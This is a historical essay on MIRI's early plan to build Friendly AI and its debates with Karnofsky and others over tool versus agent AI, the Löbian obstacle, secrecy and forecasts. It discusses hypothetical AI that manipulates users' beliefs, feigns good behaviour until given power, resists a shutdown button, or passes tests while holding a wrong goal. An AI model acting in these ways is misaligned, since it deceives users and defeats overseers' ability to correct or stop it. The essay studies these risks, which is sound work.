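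In his reply to the 2012 review, Yudkowsky argued that a tool would need the same experts as an agent, because someone has to make either system model the world accurately and identify its user within that model. He compared denying this to supposing that someone who optimises sales for an orange company could not do so for a banana company. He granted that a tool that never modified itself would spare the team one part of the work. This concession was significant because Löb's theorem had posed a problem for the institute's work on self-modification.

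Yudkowsky also thought that showing people a plan was harder than it sounded. In 2011 Karnofsky had sketched a program that predicts and scores the outcome of every possible action, then reports the action with the highest score. No program could check every possible action. Even for a Rubik's cube, where a computer can calculate exactly what any sequence of moves does, researchers took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to write a program that solves every position in 20 or fewer. A planner for the real world would have to use shortcuts, and its choice of plan would depend on the shortcuts as well as on the goal.

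People using a tool AI might have to follow plans they could not check. If it proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, they may be unable to verify that the protein will fold as predicted. The developers could require that users understand the plan, but the system would then choose what to tell them based on how it would affect their beliefs. A LessWrong reader imagined a patient asking a tool for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The tool reports that death is certain and near, and the patient commits suicide, which meets the request because it eliminates the disease at no cost.

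Karnofsky made his proposal more exact in the comments, using AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal reward-seeking agent. Developers would have the program calculate the best policy without acting on it. A fixed display program would print the policy and answer questions about its effects, and people would adjust the calculation until the policy looked safe. The display program would have no goals, including changing anyone's beliefs, so this would remove one source of manipulation. Yudkowsky replied that people would not know how to interpret AIXI's internals, because it predicts its sense data by combining a huge number of programs and its users would not know what those programs represent. They could set it to maximise some feature of the data, but nobody knew how to give it a goal about the outside world.

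Yudkowsky had good reasons for denying that a tool is safe by definition. But he did not show that a tool is as dangerous as an agent, and he admitted that he had made little progress in describing precisely what people gain when a human must approve each plan. The value of Karnofsky's alternative depends largely on the size of that gain. Muehlhauser allowed that a Friendly AI team might use tools in its research if it could do so safely. He also pointed out that because agents are powerful, a seventh team could still destroy the world by building one, even if six others carefully built only tools.

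The seventh team is a good reason not to rely on tools alone, but a weaker reason to fund the institute, which would have to finish before that team or persuade it to use the theory. Yudkowsky concluded that humanity needs full-time specialists in the whole problem, and that the institute existed to host them. Someone could accept this and still think the institute should never build an AI.

### How much had to go right

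Karnofsky also thought the institute's scenario depended on many more specific assumptions than its supporters realised. Computers were already far better than people at some tasks, and the number of such tasks kept growing. He saw no published argument that AGI would arrive in a sudden jump rather than through this gradual spread. Before AGI arrived, he thought, specialised AIs might change the world, or improve people's ability to study AGI, so much that theory from 2012 would be useless. He had told Tallinn that the institute's work was "a bit like trying to design Facebook before the Internet was in use".

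Karnofsky also suggested that an intelligent AI might turn out to be Friendly as well. Programmers judged Siri's intelligence by how well it helped people, so a successful AGI project might produce helpful behaviour without a separate theory of Friendliness. He thought it more than 90 per cent likely that the distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would end up looking meaningless or unimportant.

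Tallinn had objected in 2011 that anyone counting on better tools had to describe a plausible way for them to arrive in time. He gave AGI at least a 10 per cent chance of arriving within twenty years, an estimate Karnofsky found reasonable. Tallinn also pointed out that Karnofsky was assuming that the first AGI would be a tool, that it would have no harmful side effects, and that nobody would use it to create another kind of AGI. Tallinn put the chance that all three would hold at less than 10 per cent, and probably less than 1.

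Muehlhauser replied to the 2012 review that there was reason to worry about AI even without expecting a sudden jump or knowing much about how AGI would work. He argued that machines would eventually do most tasks, because they are easy to copy and modify, but would not necessarily do what people wanted. Research could improve the odds that they would, he wrote, and it should start early because it might take a long time. He described the Friendly AI team as a group of experts whose work would include judging which research was likely to stay relevant.

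This version of the argument is easier to defend, but it supports less of the institute's plan. It is a case for Friendliness theory, or more broadly for research on AI safety. Hanson objected to the plan to build AI because he thought a small team could not pull far ahead of everyone else, and to answer him the institute still needed something like the sudden jump. Muehlhauser did fall back on the institute's point that, even without an intelligence explosion, spare hardware could let one AI become ten billion as quickly as someone could copy it. That would make the first program very important, but it would not make the institute more likely to write it.

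### The organisation's record

Karnofsky could not judge the institute by results, since nobody had done what it was attempting, so he looked at how well it had done everything else. He found few impressive endorsements. Peter Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil supported the institute, but he gathered from their talks that neither agreed with its main claims. He thought it had avoided chances to test itself, such as developing a commercial product. Its staff believed they were unusually rational, but he saw no achievements to support this. They also spent most of their time on things other than AI or Friendliness theory. In 2009 the institute had lost $118,803 to theft, about 22 per cent of that year's budget.

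Muehlhauser conceded much of Karnofsky's criticism. He agreed that the institute's arguments were often vague, that it had not tried very hard to get endorsements, and that its staff, himself included, had often overestimated their own rationality. He said the institute had won judgments against two former employees for stolen money and recovered several thousand dollars, and that at least three people now checked the accounts. He defended the time spent on LessWrong and similar projects as the way to find money and mathematicians for a Friendly AI team. He thought commercial products would be a distraction.

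He was blunter in a comment under the review. He wrote that the donor database, strategic plan and proper bookkeeping the institute had recently introduced were "all literally from the *Nonprofits for Dummies* book", and that lack of money had not been what held it back. Poor bookkeeping does not show that a theory of AI is wrong, but it is more relevant to the plan to build Friendly AI, because donors would have to trust the same organisation to choose people of perfect discretion and never make a fatal mistake.

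Some supporters told Karnofsky that his objections did not matter, because the stakes were so high that even a tiny chance of success justified a donation. He rejected this argument as a form of Pascal's mugging. The term came from the institute's circle and refers to a thought experiment in which someone demands money by invoking enormous stakes that are almost certainly not real. Yudkowsky also rejected such arguments, and Muehlhauser replied that the institute did not think its chance of a large impact was tiny.

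### Karnofsky's later views

Karnofsky later led Open Philanthropy, which grew out of GiveWell Labs. In 2016 he made AI risk one of its main priorities, as he explained in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) wrote that he had gone from a sceptic of funding work on AI risk to an advocate. A personal document, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, explains his reasons at length.

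In 2012 Karnofsky assumed that AI experts ignored the institute because they had strong arguments against it, and that the distinction between tools and agents was probably one of them. He then moved to San Francisco and met people who worked in the field. He learned that most of their colleagues were uninterested in the risks but had no definite reasons to dismiss them. When Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought similar arguments to a wide audience in 2014, Karnofsky saw no AI researcher reply that AGI would be a tool.

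He had also learned more about the technology. In reinforcement learning, developers train a system by rewarding it for good results, and he thought this might make an effective agent easier to build than an effective tool. Deep learning, which uses large neural networks, made it very hard to see how a system reached its answers. He still saw some potential in tools but thought they would more likely prove infeasible.

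In the same account, Karnofsky recalled that the institute's staff had thought they might build AGI themselves, well ahead of everyone else. He listed this among his original reasons for thinking their plans unrealistic, and he did not withdraw that objection. He still valued feedback and testing highly, but he no longer thought useful work was impossible without them.

In 2025 Karnofsky joined Anthropic, a company that builds some of the most capable AI systems. He is married to its president and has a large financial stake in it, and he told Robert Wiblin in an interview that July that he was not a neutral party. He thought humanity was handling AI about as badly as it could, but put the odds of things going well at roughly even. He also said that an AI that wanted power might behave perfectly and wait for people to put it in charge of everything. The institute had given the same warning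 years earlier, but in 2012 Karnofsky had seen no reason to expect an AI built as a tool to deceive people.

His case for working at Anthropic resembles the institute's case for building an AI. He told Wiblin that many developers do not believe in the risks or do not care about them, and would be delighted if Anthropic dropped out of the race. He then led development of a new version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, which Anthropic (2026) published in February. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, criticised the company for dropping earlier commitments, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic argues that if it slowed down alone, less responsible developers could take the lead.

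This is the comparison in the invented example above, and Karnofsky now thinks the alternatives are bad enough to justify taking part. His position still differs from the one he criticised, because the institute wanted to finish its theory and then launch an AI it could not safely test, whereas Anthropic studies systems that already exist. Karnofsky told Wiblin that safety researchers can now often find out whether their methods work, which he had found missing in 2012.

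### Tools that became agents

Today's large language models work as both tools and agents. A model that answers questions in a chat window is a tool in Karnofsky's sense, since it produces text and the user decides what to do with it. Developers turn the same model into an agent by adding a program that carries out the commands it writes, returns the results and prompts it for the next command. This added program is close to Tallinn's master program, and it was about as easy to add as he expected. Muehlhauser was also right about the incentives, but the agents came from the leading companies, which built them openly because customers wanted them, rather than from a reckless seventh team.

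Karnofsky was right that useful tools would come first and that people could learn from them before relying on agents. Many coding agents ask permission before running a command, and users can waive this for commands they trust, much as he proposed in 2012. But he also expected people to be able to see how a tool reached its conclusions. Nobody can yet read a language model's calculation in the way he imagined, and the model's explanation of an answer is just more text it generated, which may not describe how it reached the answer. Yudkowsky's worry about plans that people cannot check therefore applies to advisers as well as agents. For example, requiring a programmer's approval adds very little safety if the programmer copies a thousand lines of code from a chatbot without reading them.

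## How the plan gave way to published research

MIRI never announced that it had given up on building a Friendly AI, but by the end of 2013 its leaders no longer insisted that MIRI had to build the AI itself. It published most of its technical work for a few years, then returned to secrecy in 2018. It held on longest to the belief that Friendliness theory was needed, and made research on it a lower priority only in 2023.

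### The turn to mathematics

The institute changed its name in January 2013. It had agreed to do so when it sold the Singularity Summit to Singularity University, because people might confuse the two organizations. MIRI (2013) added that researchers had said they could feel awkward working somewhere with a narrow or "partisan" name. The institute's mission was still to ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence benefited society.

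The bigger change came in April, when MIRI (2013) said in its strategy for the year that it would work mainly on the mathematics of Friendly AI. It would do less public outreach, because institutes at Oxford and Cambridge were taking this on and had more prestige than it could match. Muehlhauser distinguished the mathematical work from the philosophical problems, such as how to extrapolate human values, which nobody yet knew how to state precisely. He hoped that researchers would eventually turn all of these into mathematical problems.

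Muehlhauser favored mathematics mainly because it could attract outsiders. A mathematician can work on a clearly stated problem without believing anything about AI risk, whereas strategy research depends on assumptions that many academics reject. When MIRI posted a draft of its first result, Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, commented within hours. Attracting outsiders conflicted with the earlier case for secrecy, because MIRI could not interest mathematicians in problems it kept to itself. Muehlhauser compromised by concentrating on research he thought was safe to publish.

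In *Greetings from The Executive Director*, Muehlhauser told supporters that this focus on research had been the goal for about a decade. The institute had done little to reach it. According to MIRI's *2013 in Review*, most of its effort from 2006 until early 2013 went into outreach. Muehlhauser estimated that MIRI produced about as much public research on Friendly AI in 2013 as in all its earlier years combined, although he thought Yudkowsky had done far more research that was unpublished.

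MIRI held five workshops that year, attended by 35 researchers. Fifteen had doctorates, three held faculty posts, and almost all were under 30. The workshops produced results and two likely recruits, but led to less independent work than Muehlhauser had hoped. He found earlier academic research related to every open problem Yudkowsky had described, so he thought much of the work could be done in ordinary university departments. He also thought people made more progress when they had Friendly AI in mind, because a mathematician without that aim could spend all day on a related problem that didn't help.

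Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky described MIRI's purpose somewhat differently. In a comment on *Lone Genius Bias and Returns on Additional Researchers*, a LessWrong post from late 2013, Muehlhauser doubted that the most likely good outcome involved MIRI building most of a Friendly AI. He thought MIRI might still have to try if AGI came within about 20 years and no larger organisation took the problem seriously. Yudkowsky was more attached to the original aim. Replying to *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?*, he said the most obvious form of success was "actually constructing an FAI". He thought that people who did not intend to solve the whole problem would avoid its hardest parts. But he would not consider his work wasted if somebody else used it after MIRI closed.

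### The October 2013 meeting

On 27 October 2013, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser met Karnofsky, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei. Steinhardt was a graduate student in computer science at Stanford, and Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, was a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics there. Karnofsky had called the meeting because he, Steinhardt and Amodei often complained to one another about MIRI's strategy but weren't sure what it was.

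Yudkowsky told them that civilisation was not dealing with the problem, so MIRI's mission was to "just go do it". In MIRI's transcript he adds that the AI did not necessarily have to be built in "MIRI's basement". Another project could build it if, from the start, it had been far more concerned about safety than any project then in existence. He had never had much hope of handing results to an ordinary AGI project 30 years later. So he no longer claimed that MIRI had to build the AI, but he still believed that nobody could add the theory to a finished design.

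Steinhardt disagreed with Yudkowsky's demand that an AI be designed for safety from the ground up. He thought that the more technical work people did on safety, the later a project could add it. Amodei asked whether a Friendly AI could include a vision system that had learned statistically and whose workings nobody understood. Yudkowsky was mostly comfortable with this as long as the system only formed beliefs, but he worried about parts that chose actions or changed the AI's own code. His demand therefore applied to the overall architecture and allowed some opaque components.

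Yudkowsky gave two reasons for being strict about the rest. If an AI has a false belief, its predictions fail and the parts that still work can detect the error, but nothing in the world corrects a wrong goal. He also distrusted testing, because a superintelligent AI would be in a situation that its tests had not covered. A system that passes 1,000 independent trials has a 1 in 1,002 chance of failing the next one, according to Laplace's rule of succession, a standard rule in probability. Yudkowsky accepted that sort of guarantee, but it holds only if the next trial is like the others.

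Yudkowsky's example was an AI trained to produce smiles, which would make people happy in every test until it became able to produce smiley faces without people. Steinhardt and Amodei found this implausible because they thought an AI with such a crude picture of happiness would fail long before it became dangerous. Yudkowsky answered that the AI would fully understand the difference between happy people and smiley faces, and that the programmers would have misunderstood its goal. This is a good answer to their objection about competence, but it does not show how often training would produce such a goal.

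Karnofsky thought the problem was far too hard for Yudkowsky and a team he had trained. He thought it needed a large academic field, like string theory, and that people would have a better chance once they had more advanced AI to help them. Carl Shulman had made a similar argument under *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?* If 10 to 50 people could solve AI safety in less than 50 years, he wrote, a few hundred AIs of roughly human ability, running 1,200 times faster, should do it in under a month. At that speed, 50 years of thinking takes about 15 days. Wei Dai replied that such AIs might be much better at making AI more capable than at the philosophy that Friendliness required, and that people could check very little of the work in so short a time. Still, Shulman's calculation is a serious problem for the original plan, because it suggests that AIs could quickly overtake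 a small team's decades of theory.

Yudkowsky doubted that academics would do the work well. He said people who invented schemes for Friendly AI rarely attacked their own ideas the way computer security experts do. Steinhardt and Karnofsky replied that researchers in mature fields routinely criticise one another, and Amodei pointed out that Yudkowsky's only evidence came from a subject hardly anyone yet took seriously. Yudkowsky's better argument was about timing. He could not imagine everyone learning how to build a Friendly AI unless somebody had learned to build an AGI five years earlier.

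This was also why MIRI's leaders were reluctant to do everything in public. Yudkowsky estimated that getting the goal right was about 10 per cent of the work, and the rest was building the remainder of the AI so that the goal survived. The institute's old argument for secrecy therefore applied to most of the theory. Karnofsky expected that once experts recognised the technology as dangerous, they would become careful and governments would step in. He suggested studying how other dangerous technologies had developed, which would have tested that expectation better than intuition could.

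### The Löbian obstacle

MIRI's best-known open problem, which Yudkowsky had described to Baez in 2011, was how an AI can trust the version of itself that it is about to build. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) described agents that approve the construction of similar agents, which approve others in turn, like a repeating pattern of tiles.

Suppose an agent reasons in a formal system T, at least as strong as ordinary arithmetic, and takes an action b only after proving in T that b achieves its goal G. It is thinking of building a successor that follows the same rule. As before, □X means "T proves X". The argument then goes as follows:

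1. The first agent knows that its successor will do b only if □(b → G), because that is how it designed the successor.
2. To conclude that the successor's action will achieve the goal, it needs to prove □(b → G) → (b → G), or in words, that if T proves the action is good, then it is good.
3. By Löb's theorem, T can prove □X → X only if it can also prove X.
4. The first agent can therefore prove the statement in step 2 only for actions that it can already prove are good.

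This makes the successor nearly useless. It was supposed to find good actions that the first agent had not thought of, but the first agent would have to check each of them in advance.

One way out is to give the successor a weaker system. Suppose T₁ is T₀ plus the assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true, T₂ makes the same assumption about T₁, and so on. An agent using T₅ can trust a successor that uses T₄, but each generation has to be weaker than the last, and the fifth successor, which uses T₀, cannot trust a successor of its own. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to avoid this decline but considered the underlying puzzle only partly solved.

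Löb's theorem can also help programs cooperate. Patrick LaVictoire and others at the April workshop studied programs that play the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. Each program can read the other's code, and it cooperates if it can prove that the other will. Suppose a program plays a copy of itself, and let P be "both cooperate". If the program can prove P, both copies will cooperate, so P is true. The program can prove this implication, □P → P, so by Löb's theorem it can prove P, and the copies cooperate.

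Steinhardt had assumed that MIRI considered the Löbian obstacle something any Friendly AI would have to overcome. Yudkowsky told him that it might never arise in a real AI. He valued it because it was "crisp enough" for other people to work on and gave them a way to start thinking about how an AI should reason about itself. He had very few problems like that, and he thought MIRI had to solve 50 to 80 per cent of a problem before it could give the rest to anyone else. His caution about the obstacle was sensible. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) notes, as Stuart Armstrong did in 2013, that it does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Such an agent can build a successor that it expects to do well without proving that all the successor's conclusions are true. The paper sketches conditions under which this works.

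Steinhardt was more interested in how an AI could learn what people want. Yudkowsky also suggested the problem of a shutdown button, and Steinhardt proposed a program that halts whenever it reads a 1 from a particular input. Yudkowsky objected that an intelligent agent with a goal would cover the button, or build a new machine without one, because it would achieve less if it were switched off. He wanted an agent with no reason to do this. MIRI later published research on the problem under the name "corrigibility".

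### An agenda for other people

By June 2014, AI researchers had begun to ask what they and their students could do about the problem. In *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014), MIRI promised them an overview of its technical work. When recruiting for MIRI conflicted with creating a wider field, Muehlhauser still put recruiting first, because he thought the work needed full-time researchers and only MIRI offered such jobs. Publishing was partly a better way for MIRI to find people for its own team.

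MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) introduced the result that December, with six supporting papers. Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein wrote the overview, which they later renamed. In its later version, Soares and Fallenstein, in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, divided the work into three parts:

- Highly reliable agent designs. This included how an agent can model a world that contains it, how it should make decisions, how it can be uncertain about mathematical facts it has not had time to work out, and how it can trust an agent more intelligent than itself. The Löbian obstacle belongs to the last of these.
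- Error tolerance, or making sure that people can correct the mistakes they will inevitably make in the design.
- Value specification, which was mainly about how an AI could learn what to value.

MIRI's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, the web page for the agenda, described the agenda's purpose as developing basic concepts and theory for engineers to use in future. It also offered open problems to researchers who wanted to start early. Any team that read the theory before designing its AI could meet Yudkowsky's condition that safety be built in. The agenda was therefore compatible with the old plan but no longer depended on it.

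Soares replaced Muehlhauser as director in June 2015. A year later, MIRI's *New paper* (2016) announced a second agenda, on aligning advanced machine-learning systems, which would take up about half of the researchers' time. MIRI was conceding that AGI might come from the methods the rest of the field was using. The agent-foundations work also produced "logical induction" that year, a way of assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements that improves as the reasoner has more time to think. It was a notable advance in theory, but it required far too much computation to use in an AI.

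### The return to secrecy and the turn to policy

In November 2018, Soares announced that MIRI would keep most new results private unless it specifically decided to release them. Since 2017, some of its staff had been looking for new ways to build AI that would be easier to understand and align than deep learning. Soares shared Yudkowsky's earlier concern that such work might help others build more powerful AI. He also wanted researchers to be able to think without having to judge the safety of each idea or explain it to outsiders. MIRI hired engineers for the work, which brought it closer to developing AI in-house than the workshops had, although it did not announce a plan to build an AGI. It continued to publish some of its research on agent foundations.

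In December 2020, Malo Bourgon, who ran MIRI's operations, reported that the work begun in 2017 had made limited progress and that its leaders were looking for something more promising. Outsiders could learn little from this failure because they had not seen the research and could not tell whether the ideas were bad or whether a larger community might have made them work. The institute had hardly considered this drawback of secrecy in its early arguments.

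In January 2024 Bourgon, by then MIRI's chief executive, explained that it had changed its strategy during 2023. Its priorities were now policy, then public communication, then technical research. MIRI's leaders did not expect anyone to solve alignment in time, but the release of ChatGPT had started a much more serious discussion of extinction risk, including among policymakers. MIRI therefore wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards superhuman AI. Its agent-foundations researchers left during 2024 to continue their work independently.

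Yudkowsky and Soares called for a halt in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), arguing that nobody could yet build a superhuman AI safely with anything like current methods. MIRI now campaigns for an international agreement to prevent anyone from building one. Yudkowsky considers the problem as dangerous as he did in 2004, but he no longer proposes that a careful team try to solve it first.

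### The forecasts of 2013

People can now check some of the claims disputed at the October meeting. Yudkowsky said neural networks were still around but had "lost, right?" Steinhardt told him they were the hottest thing in the field. Steinhardt was right, and as of 2026 all the leading AI systems are large neural networks. Yudkowsky also believed researchers had come to prefer methods with transparent internals, but the most successful methods turned out to be very hard to interpret.

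But he was right about the incentives. He told the others that AI researchers first look for something that works, then try to understand it, and use it anyway if they can't. This is a fair description of deep learning. Steinhardt and Amodei were too optimistic in thinking that it should not be very hard to examine the internal state of a question-answering AI. Researchers can now identify some of what happens inside language models, but they still cannot read off a model's goals or check all its reasoning.

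Steinhardt and Amodei were closer to right than Yudkowsky about whether anyone could build a system that answers questions. According to an agreed summary of the disagreements (MIRI, 2014), they found such a system relatively plausible, while he thought it would be really hard. At the meeting, he guessed that one without goals would take 50 years longer to build than a Friendly AI. ChatGPT appeared nine years after the meeting. It is debatable whether a chatbot has goals, but people could use it to answer questions in ordinary English before anyone had a theory of Friendliness.

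Yudkowsky had also expected commercial AI to stay well below human levels of abstraction. He doubted that a program that had never heard of video games could watch someone play *Super Mario Bros.* and work out that the player wanted to survive. Current models understand far more complicated human aims, although they learned about them from enormous amounts of human writing. Steinhardt had predicted that an AI would form concepts of what people want just to predict their behavior. He added that those concepts would not necessarily guide its actions, and making them do so is still the harder part of the problem.

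Muehlhauser came closest to predicting how companies would build advanced AI. In his comments on *Lone Genius Bias*, he suspected that the easiest route was to "throw a ton of bodies and computing power at the problem", without any deep philosophical insight. He thought this might succeed in about 35 years if Google, China or the American National Security Agency tried it. Progress has been much faster, and companies smaller than the organizations he named have made much of it, but they have used thousands of staff and vast computing power. This counts heavily against the old hope that a few exceptional mathematicians could build advanced AI first.

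Karnofsky's side was mostly right about academic interest. When Steinhardt said he knew of nobody working on how to give an AI the right way to learn its goals, Yudkowsky predicted that this would still be true in 30 years, but it was false within four. In 2016 Amodei, Steinhardt, Christiano and others published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which described the risk of accidents in machine learning mostly in plain English and attracted many researchers. It largely followed the approach Steinhardt had recommended in a conversation that MIRI (2014) published, which was to start from badly engineered systems and society's growing reliance on them. In 2017 Christiano, Amodei and colleagues trained AI systems to pursue goals learned from human judgements, and companies later used versions of this method to train chatbots.

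Yudkowsky's question about timing still has no good answer. The field Karnofsky wanted now exists, but many of its members work for the companies racing to build AGI. Methods for making AI more capable have also advanced faster than methods for making it safe.

Yudkowsky was also too pessimistic about whether governments would pay attention. He ranked dangers from easiest to hardest to understand: asteroids, global warming, engineered viruses, nanotechnology and AI. He thought governments stopped understanding somewhere after the viruses. Karnofsky and Amodei thought it would be fairly easy to rally people behind safety. By 2026 the European Union and California both had laws that required developers of the most capable models to manage catastrophic risks or disclose how they did so. But Karnofsky had also expected that, once people recognised a technology as dangerous, they might agree not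 to do certain things with it until everyone was ready. Governments have reached no such agreement on superhuman AI, and MIRI's campaign now depends on one, which Karnofsky thought possible and Yudkowsky doubted.
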